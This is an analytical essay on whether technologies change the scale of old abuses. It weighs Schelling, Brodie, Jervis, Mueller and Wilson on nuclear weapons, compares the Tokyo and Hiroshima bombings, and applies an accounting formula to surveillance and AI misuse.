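# Whether new technologies change the scale of existing abuses: nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and AI

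## What it means for a technology to change the scale of an abuse

Mass killing happened before nuclear weapons existed, and governments spied on their citizens before anyone built a computer. Technology has made both much easier. One bomb can destroy a city, and software can follow millions of people for less than a few detectives once cost. Writers in philosophy, law, military strategy and AI policy disagree about whether this creates a new problem. On the scale-change view, a large enough fall in cost or rise in speed turns an old abuse into a new problem. On the continuity view, the technology extends what people already did, so motives, institutions and existing law matter more than the tool. Both sides use "abuse" to mean a wrong that people or governments committed before the technology existed, such as mass killing, spying on citizens, fraud or sexual harassment.

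### The argument and the reply

The two views clashed publicly in February 2026, when Anthropic, an AI company, refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life. If such surveillance is legal, Amodei wrote, that is only because the law "has not yet caught up". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, and wanted the models for "all lawful purposes", according to AP's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology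 in legal ways* (2026). Just Security, an online law journal, reported that the Pentagon's technology chief saw no need for a further restriction because law and Pentagon policy already barred the practice.

In its general form, the scale-change argument is that a technology can turn an existing abuse into a different problem by making it much easier, even if no single act is new. The existing rules developed when the abuse took a lot of labor, and that labor helped limit it. Once the labor disappears, the same rules leave room for far more of the abuse.

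The argument depends on the idea that the cost of doing something can have useful effects nobody planned. In *How AI Will Change Democracy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) gave lawsuits as an example. Suing someone is expensive, so a lawsuit signals that the plaintiff is serious. If AI made suing free, that signal would vanish and the courts would face orders of magnitude more cases. Schneier describes this by saying that "changes in degree can become changes in kind".

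Walter Maner, in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, offered a test of whether a change in degree is large enough to create a special ethical problem. If moral intuitions carry over easily from a comparable case involving some machine other than a computer, the computer has not created a special problem. Maner thought one case that qualified as special was a bank programmer who moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts and collects $6,000 a year. No thief could profit from this if each transfer cost more than half a cent, and no victim loses anything worth noticing. Theft is ancient, but intuitions about it start from a victim who is worse off. Maner had once thought that problems computers merely aggravate also deserve special status, but later gave up that view.

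Maner set this high bar to decide whether computer ethics should exist as a separate field. A police force that handles ten frauds a year will need different methods for five thousand, whether or not the additional cases raise a new moral question.

The continuity view starts from the same fact, that the abuse is old, and concludes that the technology is not the problem. If people committed the abuse without the tool, the remedy lies with those people and with the rules that already forbid it. In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson called the corresponding approach to rules, which applies existing norms to the new situation, the "traditionalist account". Lawyers took this approach when they extended property law to software. Johnson granted that it makes good use of experience but thought it too mechanical, because someone must first decide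 what the new thing is. For example, the privacy that people expect for e-mail depends on whether they compare it to a postcard, a letter or a phone call, and no existing rule settles which comparison to use.

Johnson takes a position between these two views, arguing that computers produce "new species of traditional moral issues". A company could always have recorded every sale and filmed every employee, but only with great trouble and expense. Computers made the recording effortless, so a customer who buys something now also leaves a lasting record. The wrong, if there is one, is still an invasion of privacy, but the old norms were based on circumstances that no longer exist.

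Neither argument is valid as it stands, because both leave out how capacity relates to incidence. Capacity is how much of an abuse people could commit with the means available, and incidence is how often it actually happens or how many people it reaches in a given period. If an abuse is older than a tool, people can commit it without the tool, but the tool may still add to it. A tool that makes an abuse easier increases how much of it could happen, but not necessarily how much does.

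### Five things that "scale" can mean

Incidence is only one of the quantities that people have in mind when they talk about scale. At least five are in use:

- **The worst single event**, or the most harm that one act can do. In August 1945 one bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima.
- **Incidence.** A police force that tapped fifty phones last year and five thousand this year has raised the incidence of tapping a hundredfold.
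- **Unit cost**, the money and labor for one instance. An FBI agent on foot costs about $50 for each hour of following a suspect, by the estimate of Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, and a GPS device does the job for far less.
- **The number of people able to do it.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with ease.
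- **Speed.** Armies could exterminate a defeated people without nuclear weapons, but the weapons "can do it quickly", as the strategist Thomas Schelling put it in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966).

A technology can change one of these greatly and another hardly at all. Nuclear weapons made the worst single event far worse and killing far faster, yet only a handful of governments own any. In Maner's bank fraud, the worst single event is trivial, but the unit cost is near zero and the fraud reaches 100,000 people every month. Johnson's example of a computer virus combines wide reach with a low bar for entry, since one person at a keyboard can affect thousands of people.

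"AI changes the scale of surveillance" can therefore be true if "scale" means unit cost but unproven if it means incidence. A drop in the price of tracking a car is direct evidence about unit cost, but showing that surveillance has become more common also requires evidence that the police tracked more cars.

### An accounting formula

A simple product shows how the pieces fit together:

**incidents per year = people willing × share of them able × acts each attempts × share not deterred or blocked**

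The willing are people who would commit the abuse if they had the means and nothing to fear. The last factor covers whatever then stops them, such as the threat of punishment or a spam filter. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Willing | Able | Acts each | Not deterred or blocked | Incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | 1,000 | 1% | 2 | 50% | 10 |
| After it, same defenses | 1,000 | 50% | 20 | 50% | 5,000 |
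| After it, much stronger defenses | 1,000 | 50% | 20 | 0.1% | 10 |

At the start, ten of the thousand willing people are able to act. Together they make twenty attempts, and half succeed. The technology then enables five hundred people to make twenty attempts each. Capacity rises 500-fold, from 20 attempts to 10,000, because fifty times as many people can act and each can make ten times as many attempts. If half the attempts still succeed, there are 5,000 incidents. If only one in a thousand succeeds, there are ten, the same number as before the technology.

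A huge rise in capacity need not produce a single extra victim, which supports the continuity view, but defences have to improve greatly to prevent any increase. Suppose attempts rise from 20 to 10,000 while defenders go from stopping half of them to stopping 99%. The defenders have done very well by most standards, yet incidents still rise tenfold, from ten to a hundred. Keeping incidents at ten would require stopping 99.9% of attempts.

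Researchers use versions of this product with more factors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success to get an expected yearly loss in dollars. They define "volume uplift" as the number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it, and "efficacy uplift" as the same ratio for the chance of success. In the last row of the table, the volume uplift is 500 and the efficacy uplift is 1/500, so they cancel. An equation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the baseline volume of attacks from the volume that AI adds. A count of all AI-assisted crimes overstates the technology's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing tools already allowed, because many of those crimes would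 have happened anyway.

The factors are not independent, although multiplying them makes them look so. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argued that ability and motive may be negatively correlated for the most destructive acts, because someone with the training to release a plague usually has a career and a stable life to lose. The share of able people among the willing may therefore be far below the share in the whole population. An AI system that could coach an untrained person through the work would break that link, and the second factor could jump from almost nothing to a large fraction at once. Amodei also conceded that violent people do not choose to do everything a model makes possible, since a project that takes months may demand more patience than most of them have, but he thought this "very flimsy protection".

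Defenders react too, but Murray and colleagues left this out of their models because they thought attackers probably take up AI faster than defenders do. Their estimates are therefore closer to the second row of the table than to the third. They also noted that a higher success rate may attract new attackers. But the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest driver of change in any of their nine attack scenarios. The estimators, mostly language models prompted to play experts, attributed this to the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. A cheaper tool does not remove these limits by itself, so it need not lead each offender to make many more attempts.

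The product cannot measure a change in scale for an attack that nobody yet attempts, such as unskilled hackers going after a uranium-processing plant, because the baseline is zero and no ratio exists. Existing abuses have a baseline, but it is often badly measured because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often conceal their losses. When nine security specialists estimated the factors for one ransomware scenario, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed one.

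The product also counts every incident equally. This matters little for phone taps but a great deal for nuclear war, where a single incident could outweigh everything else. A long run of years without a nuclear attack is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of an attack were 1% every year, again an invented figure, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would still be about 45%.

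### Why nuclear weapons and surveillance

Nuclear weapons and surveillance technology both greatly increased the capacity for an existing abuse, but only with surveillance does use seem to have risen along with capacity. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since, although several have built arsenals far larger than those two bombs. Following someone once took up a person's working day, whereas phones, payment cards and apps now routinely record people's activities. Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, described this as a change from "manual and individual" to "bulk and mass".

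A government considering a nuclear strike may face an enemy who can strike back, which affects the last factor in the formula. The nuclear taboo, a norm against any use of the weapons, may also reduce the number of governments willing to use them. People under surveillance often do not know it and have nothing to retaliate with. They rely on the law and the expectations of officials and voters for protection. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought that once the technical capacity exists, the political expectation is the only protection left.

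Surveillance and the use of nuclear weapons are both harder to count than the contrast implies. Governments keep much of their surveillance secret. Nuclear weapons can coerce people without being detonated. Schelling argued that violence succeeds best when a government threatens it and never has to carry it out. A count of detonations therefore misses every time the threat alone made someone give way.

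## The view that nuclear weapons changed the scale of mass violence

The best advocates of the view that nuclear weapons changed mass violence argue that a government can now destroy a city faster, with fewer people, and without winning the war first. They admit that the number of deaths at Hiroshima does not show a change, because a conventional air raid had killed about as many people in Tokyo five months earlier.

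### Tokyo and Hiroshima

On the night of March 9, 1945, 334 American B-29 bombers took off from the Mariana Islands to burn the most crowded part of Tokyo. Their commander, Curtis LeMay, had given up bombing factories from high altitude by day, and he sent the planes in low at night with incendiaries and no ammunition for their guns. According to *Urban Area Attacks*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, the fires were out of control within half an hour and burned out 15.8 square miles. The official death toll was 83,793.

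On August 6 a single plane dropped a single bomb on Hiroshima. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the US government had set up to study the results of bombing, later sent teams to Japan to measure the damage. One of its reports, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946), compared the atomic attacks with the Tokyo raid and with the average of 93 raids on Japanese cities:

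| | Tokyo, March 9 | Average of 93 raids | Hiroshima | Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes | 279 | 173 | 1 | 1 |
| Bomb load | 1,667 tons | 1,129 tons | 1 atomic bomb | 1 atomic bomb |
| Area destroyed (square miles) | 15.8 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Dead or missing | 83,600 | 1,850 | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 5,300 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Residents per square mile | 130,000 | unknown | 35,000 | 65,000 |

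The Hiroshima bomb killed no more people than the Tokyo fire raid and destroyed less than a third of the area, but the attack took far fewer airmen. A B-29 normally carried eleven men, so roughly 3,000 airmen flew over Tokyo that night. One crew dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, and two other planes went with it to take measurements and photographs. The death tolls are rough. The Survey's summary report gave 60,000 to 70,000 for Hiroshima, and later estimates, which include people who died in the following months, are about 140,000. Later estimates for Tokyo are around 100,000.

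The atomic bomb was also far deadlier for the people within its reach. Dividing deaths per square mile by residents per square mile suggests that about 4% of the people in the burned part of Tokyo died, against about 43% in the destroyed part of Hiroshima. The estimate is crude because some victims died outside the destroyed areas, but that can't explain such a wide gap. Surprise probably explains much of it. The all-clear had sounded in Hiroshima 45 minutes before the explosion, and people there paid little attention to small groups of planes, according to *The Effects of the Atomic Bombings*, also part of the Survey's work. Nearly all the city's schoolchildren were working outdoors. The Tokyo raid lasted three hours, and many people reached rivers, canals and firebreaks.

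Tokyo was also the most successful fire raid of the war, so it makes conventional bombing look more destructive than it usually was. Over the next ten days LeMay sent forces of about the same size to Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe. The Osaka raid left fewer than 5,000 people dead or missing, and the Kobe raid fewer than 3,000. The first raid on Nagoya burned only two square miles, partly because there was little wind to spread the fires. The first three raids used up well over a month's supply of incendiaries, and for Kobe the crews had to load a type that worked less well on houses.

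The Survey also estimated that matching the effects of the Hiroshima bomb would have taken 210 B-29s, each carrying ten tons of conventional bombs. Matching the physical damage would have required 1,600 tons of high explosives and incendiaries, and matching the casualties another 500 tons of fragmentation bombs. The summary report, published a few weeks later, put the number of bombers at 220. For Nagasaki, where hills shielded much of the city, the two estimates were 120 and 125.

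These figures give the continuity view some support. By July 1945 American planes were dropping 42,700 tons of bombs a month on Japan, equivalent to about twenty Hiroshimas at 2,100 tons each, and commanders planned to reach 115,000 tons. By this measure, the United States could already destroy cities rapidly without the atomic bomb. But the Survey assumed that the 210 bombers would meet the same conditions as the one plane did, although the approach of so many bombers would have sent people to whatever shelter they had. The estimate is therefore probably about right for the damage to buildings but too low to match the deaths.

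### Thermonuclear weapons and today's arsenals

Conventional bombers could match the destructive power of nuclear weapons for only a few years. The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen, and its designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. The first American test, in November 1952, released as much energy as about 10 million tons of TNT, some 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Allied planes dropped about 3.4 million tons of bombs in Europe and the Pacific during the whole of the Second World War, according to the Survey's totals.

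Comparing explosions by tonnage exaggerates the difference, because a very large bomb wastes much of its energy on destroying the center of the target many times over. The radius of a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power:

**700^(2/3) ≈ 80**

A bomb 700 times as powerful therefore flattens about 80 times the area. By the Survey's method, destroying that area with conventional bombs would take about 17,000 B-29 loads, and American factories built fewer than 4,000 B-29s in all. The 1952 device was too heavy to use as a weapon, but by 1954 the United States had hydrogen bombs that planes could carry. Most long-range warheads today are much smaller, at roughly 100 to 500 kilotons, but still about seven to thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

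Kristensen and Korda (2026), in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, estimated that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and Russia and the United States owned about 83% of these. Governments had deployed about 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads on missiles and at air bases, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert.

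The total number of warheads worldwide is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart warheads they retired earlier. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 in a year, and China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Official figures on those forces had also come from the treaty, so outside estimates are now based on less information.

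### Schelling's ice pick

Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear weapons had transformed war, but not because of how many people they could kill. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* he rejected the popular claim that humans had only now gained the power to destroy much of their species. Japan was defenseless by August 1945, he wrote, and American forces could probably have killed its whole population through bombing, invasion, blockade and, if necessary, deliberately spread disease. Nuclear weapons could do little to defenseless people that "cannot be done with an ice pick", and buying the ice picks would not have strained the American economy. He added that in 1945 the US Army had enough bullets to kill everyone in the world, or could easily have bought them.

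Schelling thought the main difference was speed. When the Crusaders took Jerusalem in 1099, they killed and burned "while the mood was on them", and with time to think they might have spared much of what they destroyed. A nuclear war could start and end in the time one person can stay awake, so the people in charge might never get past the mood in which they started it. Surrender or negotiation had usually ended earlier wars before they reached the worst possible violence. If a whole war can happen in an afternoon, restraint has to begin during the fighting. Schelling cited the Korean War, in which both sides fought hard but the United States used no nuclear weapons and kept its attacks out of China.

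Control of violence also moved to fewer people. Before and after the First World War, writers had feared mass armies, because it took millions of people with bayonets and machine guns to ruin a continent. By the 1960s a small number of trained pilots could carry bombs powerful enough to kill tens of millions. Schelling saw decisions about war becoming centralized and moving away from ordinary politics, and worried that computer programs might end human control of a war once it began. Kristensen and Korda reported that AI now contributes to many of the systems governments use to command their nuclear forces. Analysts assume that it mostly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring and does not decide on launches or targets, but secrecy makes this hard to check.

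Nuclear weapons also let a country do decisive harm to an enemy's people without first defeating its army. In both world wars, an army generally had to win first. German soldiers in the First World War could not have massacred French civilians by the million without breaking through the Allied lines. Bombers began to get around this in the Second World War, but in Europe they could not win by terror alone. With nuclear weapons, Schelling wrote, "Victory is no longer a prerequisite for hurting the enemy." A side that is losing can still destroy the other's cities. The winner may also be unable to show mercy after victory, if it had to destroy the country to defeat its army.

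Schelling's last point was that destruction on this scale had always been possible, but with nuclear weapons "there is an expectation that it would be done." He thought Americans of his day could imagine killing 200 million Russians in a war, though they could not have imagined killing 80 million Japanese in World War II. Killing that many was possible in 1945, but nobody seriously considered it.

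### Why a slow massacre is harder to finish

Schelling's concession that a defenseless population could be killed with ice picks as well as with nuclear weapons makes his case stronger. He said that the Americans of 1945 had no reason to exterminate the Japanese and that, even with a reason, they would not have continued once the anger of the war had passed. A massacre by hand takes thousands of people who go on killing for months, just as following a suspect once took detectives who watched him all day. At any point the killers may lose the will to continue, their commanders may change their minds, or a new government may stop the killing.

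A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a campaign needs *n* separate decisions to continue, and that each time there is a chance *q* that someone stops it. The chance that it runs to the end is

**(1 − q)ⁿ**

Suppose a government has to decide every week for a year whether to continue a mass killing, with a 10% chance of stopping each time. The chance that it finishes is 0.9⁵², or about 0.4%. If it has to decide only once, the chance is 90%. These numbers are invented, and the government's motives and the number of intended victims are the same in both cases. In the accounting formula, the difference appears in the share of attempts not blocked, since attackers can block their own attempt by changing their minds.

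Schelling already granted that people could always have killed millions by hand, so defenders of the continuity view do not answer him by pointing this out. A better reply is that slow killing is less likely to stop than he supposed. The formula treats each decision as a fresh chance to stop, but people who have already killed or lost a great many may find it harder to stop, since stopping would mean admitting that it was for nothing. Schelling noted that the First World War could have ended at any time after the Battle of the Marne in 1914, and that leaders had plenty of time to count the dead and discuss terms, yet they fought for four more years. He answered that the war did end, and that the victors then had no stomach for killing Germans with bayonets on the scale that nuclear weapons allow. One war cannot show how often killers stop, but his argument requires them to stop fairly often.

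Nuclear war also does not have to be fast. Schelling imagined a world in which a country could drop only one bomb a day. Such a war would resemble a huge campaign of terrorism, with time to bargain between the bombing of one city and the next. Fear of losing their weapons pushes governments to fire quickly, but a government whose missiles would survive an attack can wait. The time left for second thoughts therefore depends partly on how governments build, protect and plan to use their arsenals. At least 2,100 warheads are on high alert, which shows that some governments still want to be able to act fast.

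### When both sides can do it

Two decades before Schelling, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) granted in *Implications for Military Policy* that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as well as an atomic bomb. He thought the bomb's main effect would be to concentrate the violence in time, so that people who had been horrified by wars lasting four or five years now feared wars lasting a few days. He also predicted that the bomb would kill more people for a given amount of damage, because a city can prepare for a great air force more easily than for a few planes at extreme altitude. The figures from Tokyo and Hiroshima fit that prediction.

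J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, had called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. Otherwise, he argued, even the winner would suffer more destruction than any defeated nation in history, and no victory would be worth that. To be deterred, an attacker only had to believe there was a good chance of retaliation. The American military had existed to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

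This was advice as much as prediction. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and Brodie expected that a country able to use it without fear of nuclear retaliation would be more tempted to attack. The restraint he described depends on deterrence, so each side has to keep weapons that can survive a first strike.

By 1988, when the political scientist Robert Jervis took up the argument in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, whoever struck first. Jervis wrote that the important fact about nuclear weapons was "mutual kill" rather than "overkill". He thought three things mattered together: how much the weapons destroy, how fast they do it, and that neither side would escape.

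Schneier's remark that changes in degree can become changes in kind does not specify where that happens. For war, Jervis suggested asking whether a country came out better off than it went in, or whether it did better by fighting than it would have done by giving the enemy what it demanded. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but far better off than if they had yielded to Hitler, so it made sense to fight. Jervis argued that both sides in an all-out nuclear war would have done better to make the concessions, so war at that level of destruction is no longer a way to get or protect anything.

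Jervis was answering another political scientist, John Mueller, who thought that the memory of the world wars would have kept the great powers at peace even without the bomb. Jervis replied that the Second World War destroyed the Axis governments but not their countries. Most of their people survived, and many later prospered. The Allies survived too, so an ambitious government could hope to be on the winning side of such a war. Without nuclear weapons, he argued, governments would keep looking for quick, easy victories like Germany's in 1939–40 and Israel's in 1967. Leaders in a long conventional war also have time to negotiate before the losses become unbearable, which they cannot count on in a nuclear war.

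The argument is strong where two nuclear powers face each other, and mutual vulnerability explains why the superpowers were cautious. It does not explain why a nuclear power would spare an enemy with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally. Such a country could suffer the same destruction at the same speed without being able to retaliate in kind. Japan was in this position when Hiroshima was bombed.

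### Which kinds of scale changed

The case is strongest for the speed of killing and for the worst single event. Killing became faster as soon as nuclear weapons were used in 1945. The bombing of Hiroshima was about as deadly as the firebombing of Tokyo, but hydrogen bombs later made possible a single attack far deadlier than any raid by a fleet of conventional bombers. An all-out nuclear war would be worse still. Jervis thought its worldwide effects would be ten times those of any earlier war, though he did not expect it to wipe out humanity. This is a forecast, since nobody has fought such a war, but it does not depend on fine details when thousands of warheads are ready for use.

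Nuclear weapons also lowered the cost of destroying a city, but not immediately. One bomber crew could do what had taken hundreds, but the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time, so the two dropped on Japan were very expensive. Destroying a city became cheap only when governments built warheads by the thousand and could spread the cost over all of them.

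Nuclear weapons let a handful of people in a nuclear-armed government start violence on a scale that once needed the cooperation of millions. They did not greatly increase the number of people able to commit mass violence, as they would have if anyone could buy a bomb. Far fewer governments have nuclear weapons than have armies that could massacre civilians.

None of this shows that mass violence has become more frequent. Schelling's expectation that the destruction "would be done" is about what would happen in a major war, not how often major wars occur. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Brodie and Jervis both gave reasons why the most destructive wars should become rarer once each side can destroy the other.

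Nuclear weapons could make great-power wars rarer and still raise the expected number of deaths. If a nuclear war between great powers would be ten times as deadly as a conventional one, nuclear weapons must make great-power wars less than a tenth as likely to lower expected deaths. For example, if the yearly risk of a great-power war were 2% without nuclear weapons and 0.5% with them (both figures are invented), the weapons would prevent three out of four wars, but expected deaths would still be two and a half times as high.

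## The view that mass violence never depended on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have caused almost none of the deaths in wars and massacres since 1945. Defenders of the continuity view can grant that one warhead would do more harm than a fleet of B-29s. But they argue that governments and armed groups that wanted to kill have always found the means, and that nuclear weapons have so far added very little to the death toll.

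### Killing with ordinary means

*The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence*, by the nuclear-policy writer Ward Wilson, gives estimates of 50 to 70 million deaths in the Second World War, about 47 million of them civilian. The two atomic bombs killed perhaps 200,000 people, less than half of one percent of the total. German forces and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews by shooting, gas and starvation. Between 1959 and 1961 tens of millions of people starved in China, largely because officials took grain that villagers needed to eat. Historians disagree about how many of those deaths to count as killings.

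Some earlier wars killed a larger share of the population than either world war. Wilson put civilian deaths at about 20% of the population in Germany during the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, and at 58% in Paraguay during its war against its neighbors in the 1860s. The Paraguayan figure depends on a disputed estimate of the prewar population, but nobody doubts that the losses were enormous. Soldiers in both wars fought with muskets and cannon, and many of the deaths came from hunger and disease.

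Rwanda shows how fast people can kill with simple weapons. After unknown attackers shot down the president's plane on April 6, 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government and set out to kill the Tutsi minority. By early July they had killed between 500,000 and 800,000 Tutsis, about 80% of those in the country, and tens of thousands of Hutus, according to *Festive Days of Killing*, a study of the sounds of the massacres. That is roughly 5,500 to 9,000 Tutsis a day, enough to match the toll of Hiroshima, about 140,000 by the later estimates, every two to four weeks.

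The range is wide because nobody is sure how many Tutsis lived in Rwanda before the genocide. The demographer William Seltzer estimated 657,000, but some critics think the census behind that figure undercounted Tutsis, as Human Rights Watch's *Numbers* explains. If 80% of 657,000 died, the toll was about 525,000. At the same rate, a toll of 800,000 would require a Tutsi population of a million.

The usual weapon in the Rwandan genocide was the machete, a farm tool. Verwimp (2006), in *Machetes and Firearms*, reports that most households owned one, and uses a survivors' association's records from one prefecture to study when the killers chose guns instead. Guns also mattered, but they were ordinary weapons that any army has. Des Forges (1999), in *Leave None to Tell the Story*, describes soldiers and police opening fire on churches and schools full of refugees, after which crowds with machetes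 and clubs killed the people still alive.

Killing with machetes took many people. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated in *The Order of Genocide* (2006) that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide, or two to five victims for each killer. Local officials organized much of the killing, and men at roadblocks picked out Tutsis by the ethnic group printed on their identity cards. In 1998 a United Nations tribunal convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of the commune of Taba, of genocide. Controlling machetes would have been hopeless in a country of farmers, so preventing the genocide would have required dealing with the government and its militias.

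Rwanda is also evidence against the idea that a massacre by hand tends to stall because so many people have to keep choosing to continue. They kept choosing it for weeks, until there were few Tutsis left within reach. The killing ended when the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mostly Tutsi rebel army, won the war. (Its soldiers killed 30,000 to 50,000 civilians themselves.)

Still, the killers could murder people only in neighborhoods they controlled, and they lost those neighborhoods as the rebels advanced. Wilson noted that most genocides happen inside the killers' own country. In about 3,000 years of warfare, he found only one war that aimed to exterminate a foreign enemy, Rome's destruction of Carthage. Culp, in *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"*, objected that this count depends entirely on Wilson's narrow definition. Even so, a government without nuclear weapons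 can destroy a minority under its own rule, but it would have to conquer a foreign country before it could do the same there.

### Mueller on the long peace

Defenders of the continuity view also have to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war against each other. John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that they would have stayed at peace without the bomb. Both emerged from the Second World War dominant in their own regions, so neither had a grievance worth another world war. Soviet leaders preferred subversion and revolution to open conquest. And everyone remembered a war that had killed some 50 million people and knew that a small conflict could grow into another one.

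He compared the two kinds of war to jumping out of a window. A jump from the 50th floor is probably more frightening than one from the 5th, but anyone even slightly content with life will refuse both.

Mueller disputed the common claim among American strategists that only the bomb kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. He argued that Stalin had seen what American industry could do, since it had supplied his own army with 409,526 trucks and half a pound of food a day for every soldier. If the Soviets had overrun Europe, they would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, holding new territory and waiting for the United States to mobilize.

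Jervis thought the Americans might not have returned to Europe if the Soviets had pushed them off the continent. The horror of refighting the Second World War, which Mueller thought would deter the Soviets, might have persuaded Washington to make peace instead. A Soviet leader could have gambled on that. For many years, most American officials believed the Soviets could win a conventional war in Europe without heavy losses.

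Nobody can test how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons. Mueller's case depends heavily on the great powers being satisfied with the status quo, because the memory of the First World War did not stop Germany and Japan, which wanted territory, from starting the Second. He admitted that nuclear weapons might help if someone like Hitler took over a major power, and called this insurance against an unlikely calamity. That insurance looks more useful now than it did in 1988, because Russia has been trying to take territory from Ukraine by force since 2014.

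If Mueller is right, nuclear weapons made great-power war deadlier without making it less likely. His reassurance rests on his belief that major war was dying out anyway.

### Wilson on destroying cities

Wilson attacked deterrence more directly, arguing that the theory assumes a threat to destroy cities gives decisive leverage and that the history of war contradicts this. Genghis Khan wiped out several cities of the Khwarazmian Empire in Central Asia in 1220, and others were still resisting three years later. A Catholic army burned Magdeburg in 1631, and the Thirty Years' War went on for another 17 years. Germany did not surrender until two years after the destruction of Hamburg in 1943.

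*The Winning Weapon?* (Wilson, 2007) uses Japanese, Soviet and American archives to argue that even the bombing of Hiroshima played almost no part in Japan's surrender. American planes had already burned dozens of Japanese cities. The six men who ran the war hardly mentioned that campaign in surviving records, whereas the Soviet attack of August 9 caused an immediate crisis among them. Blaming a miraculous new weapon afterwards let them save face. Other historians, including Sadao Asada, think the shock of the bomb did more than the Soviet attack to bring about the surrender. The Soviet attack came three days after Hiroshima, which makes their effects hard to separate.

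Culp replied that Wilson had confused the decision to surrender with the decision to start a war. Leaders already at war have lost soldiers, made promises and built up hatred, so they may fight on after losing a city, whereas leaders still at peace can avoid losing any city by not attacking. Nearly all of Wilson's examples are about surrender, which comes after deterrence has failed. Some are weak even as evidence about surrender. The ruler of Khwarazm, for example, fled when the Mongols came and had little attachment to the people they killed.

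Wilson's better evidence is that non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear ones. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Culp doubted that anyone believed Britain would use nuclear weapons over the Falklands. If so, there was no credible nuclear threat that could have failed to deter Argentina. The attack on Israel is harder to dismiss, because Egypt knew about Israel's nuclear program and Syrian forces nearly drove the Israelis off the Golan Heights.

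In his answer to Culp, Wilson granted that nuclear deterrence works some of the time, but said that this is not good enough because a single failure could be a catastrophe. That argument is much better than the one about cities, and it does not depend on the example of Genghis Khan.

### Lieber and Press on the nuclear revolution

In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press (2021) argued that defeated nations had faced annihilation long before 1945, and that the prospect had not stopped wars. They also pointed out that nuclear powers went on racing for better weapons, collecting allies and fighting over strategic territory. Jervis and others, who called the effect of nuclear weapons on world politics the "nuclear revolution", had expected countries that could destroy each other to feel secure and compete less.

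*The myth of the nuclear revolution* (Craig and Amadae, 2021), a review of Lieber and Press's book, answered that Rome destroyed Carthage because Romans chose to, whereas a general nuclear war would ruin whole countries, including allies that neither side wished to punish, without anyone having chosen it. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told President Eisenhower that eight bombs would finish Britain. Craig and Amadae also thought Lieber and Press had given too much weight to military planning. American officers planned throughout the Cold War to win a nuclear war, but presidents made concessions when war looked possible over Berlin and Cuba, even though the United States had far more weapons than the Soviet Union.

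Lieber and Press did not claim that a war between nuclear powers is likely. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews their book and three others that doubt the nuclear revolution, and finds that all four treat nuclear war and major conventional war between nuclear states as improbable. The dispute is mostly about peacetime competition, which matters less here than how many people die.

Lieber and Press also argued in the book that better sensors and more accurate missiles may soon let the United States destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be launched. This counts against the reassuring version of the continuity view. If they are right, deterrence is less stable than Jervis thought, and a frightened government has more reason to fire first.

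### Why nobody has used one since 1945

In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow warned on the front page of the *New York Times* that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers cut their arsenals drastically. The arsenals grew, but no such war happened. According to *How Dangerous?* (Gavin 2020), the world has since been through countless crises, and even wars involving nuclear-armed states, without anyone using the weapons. There are several explanations for this, which apply to different cases.

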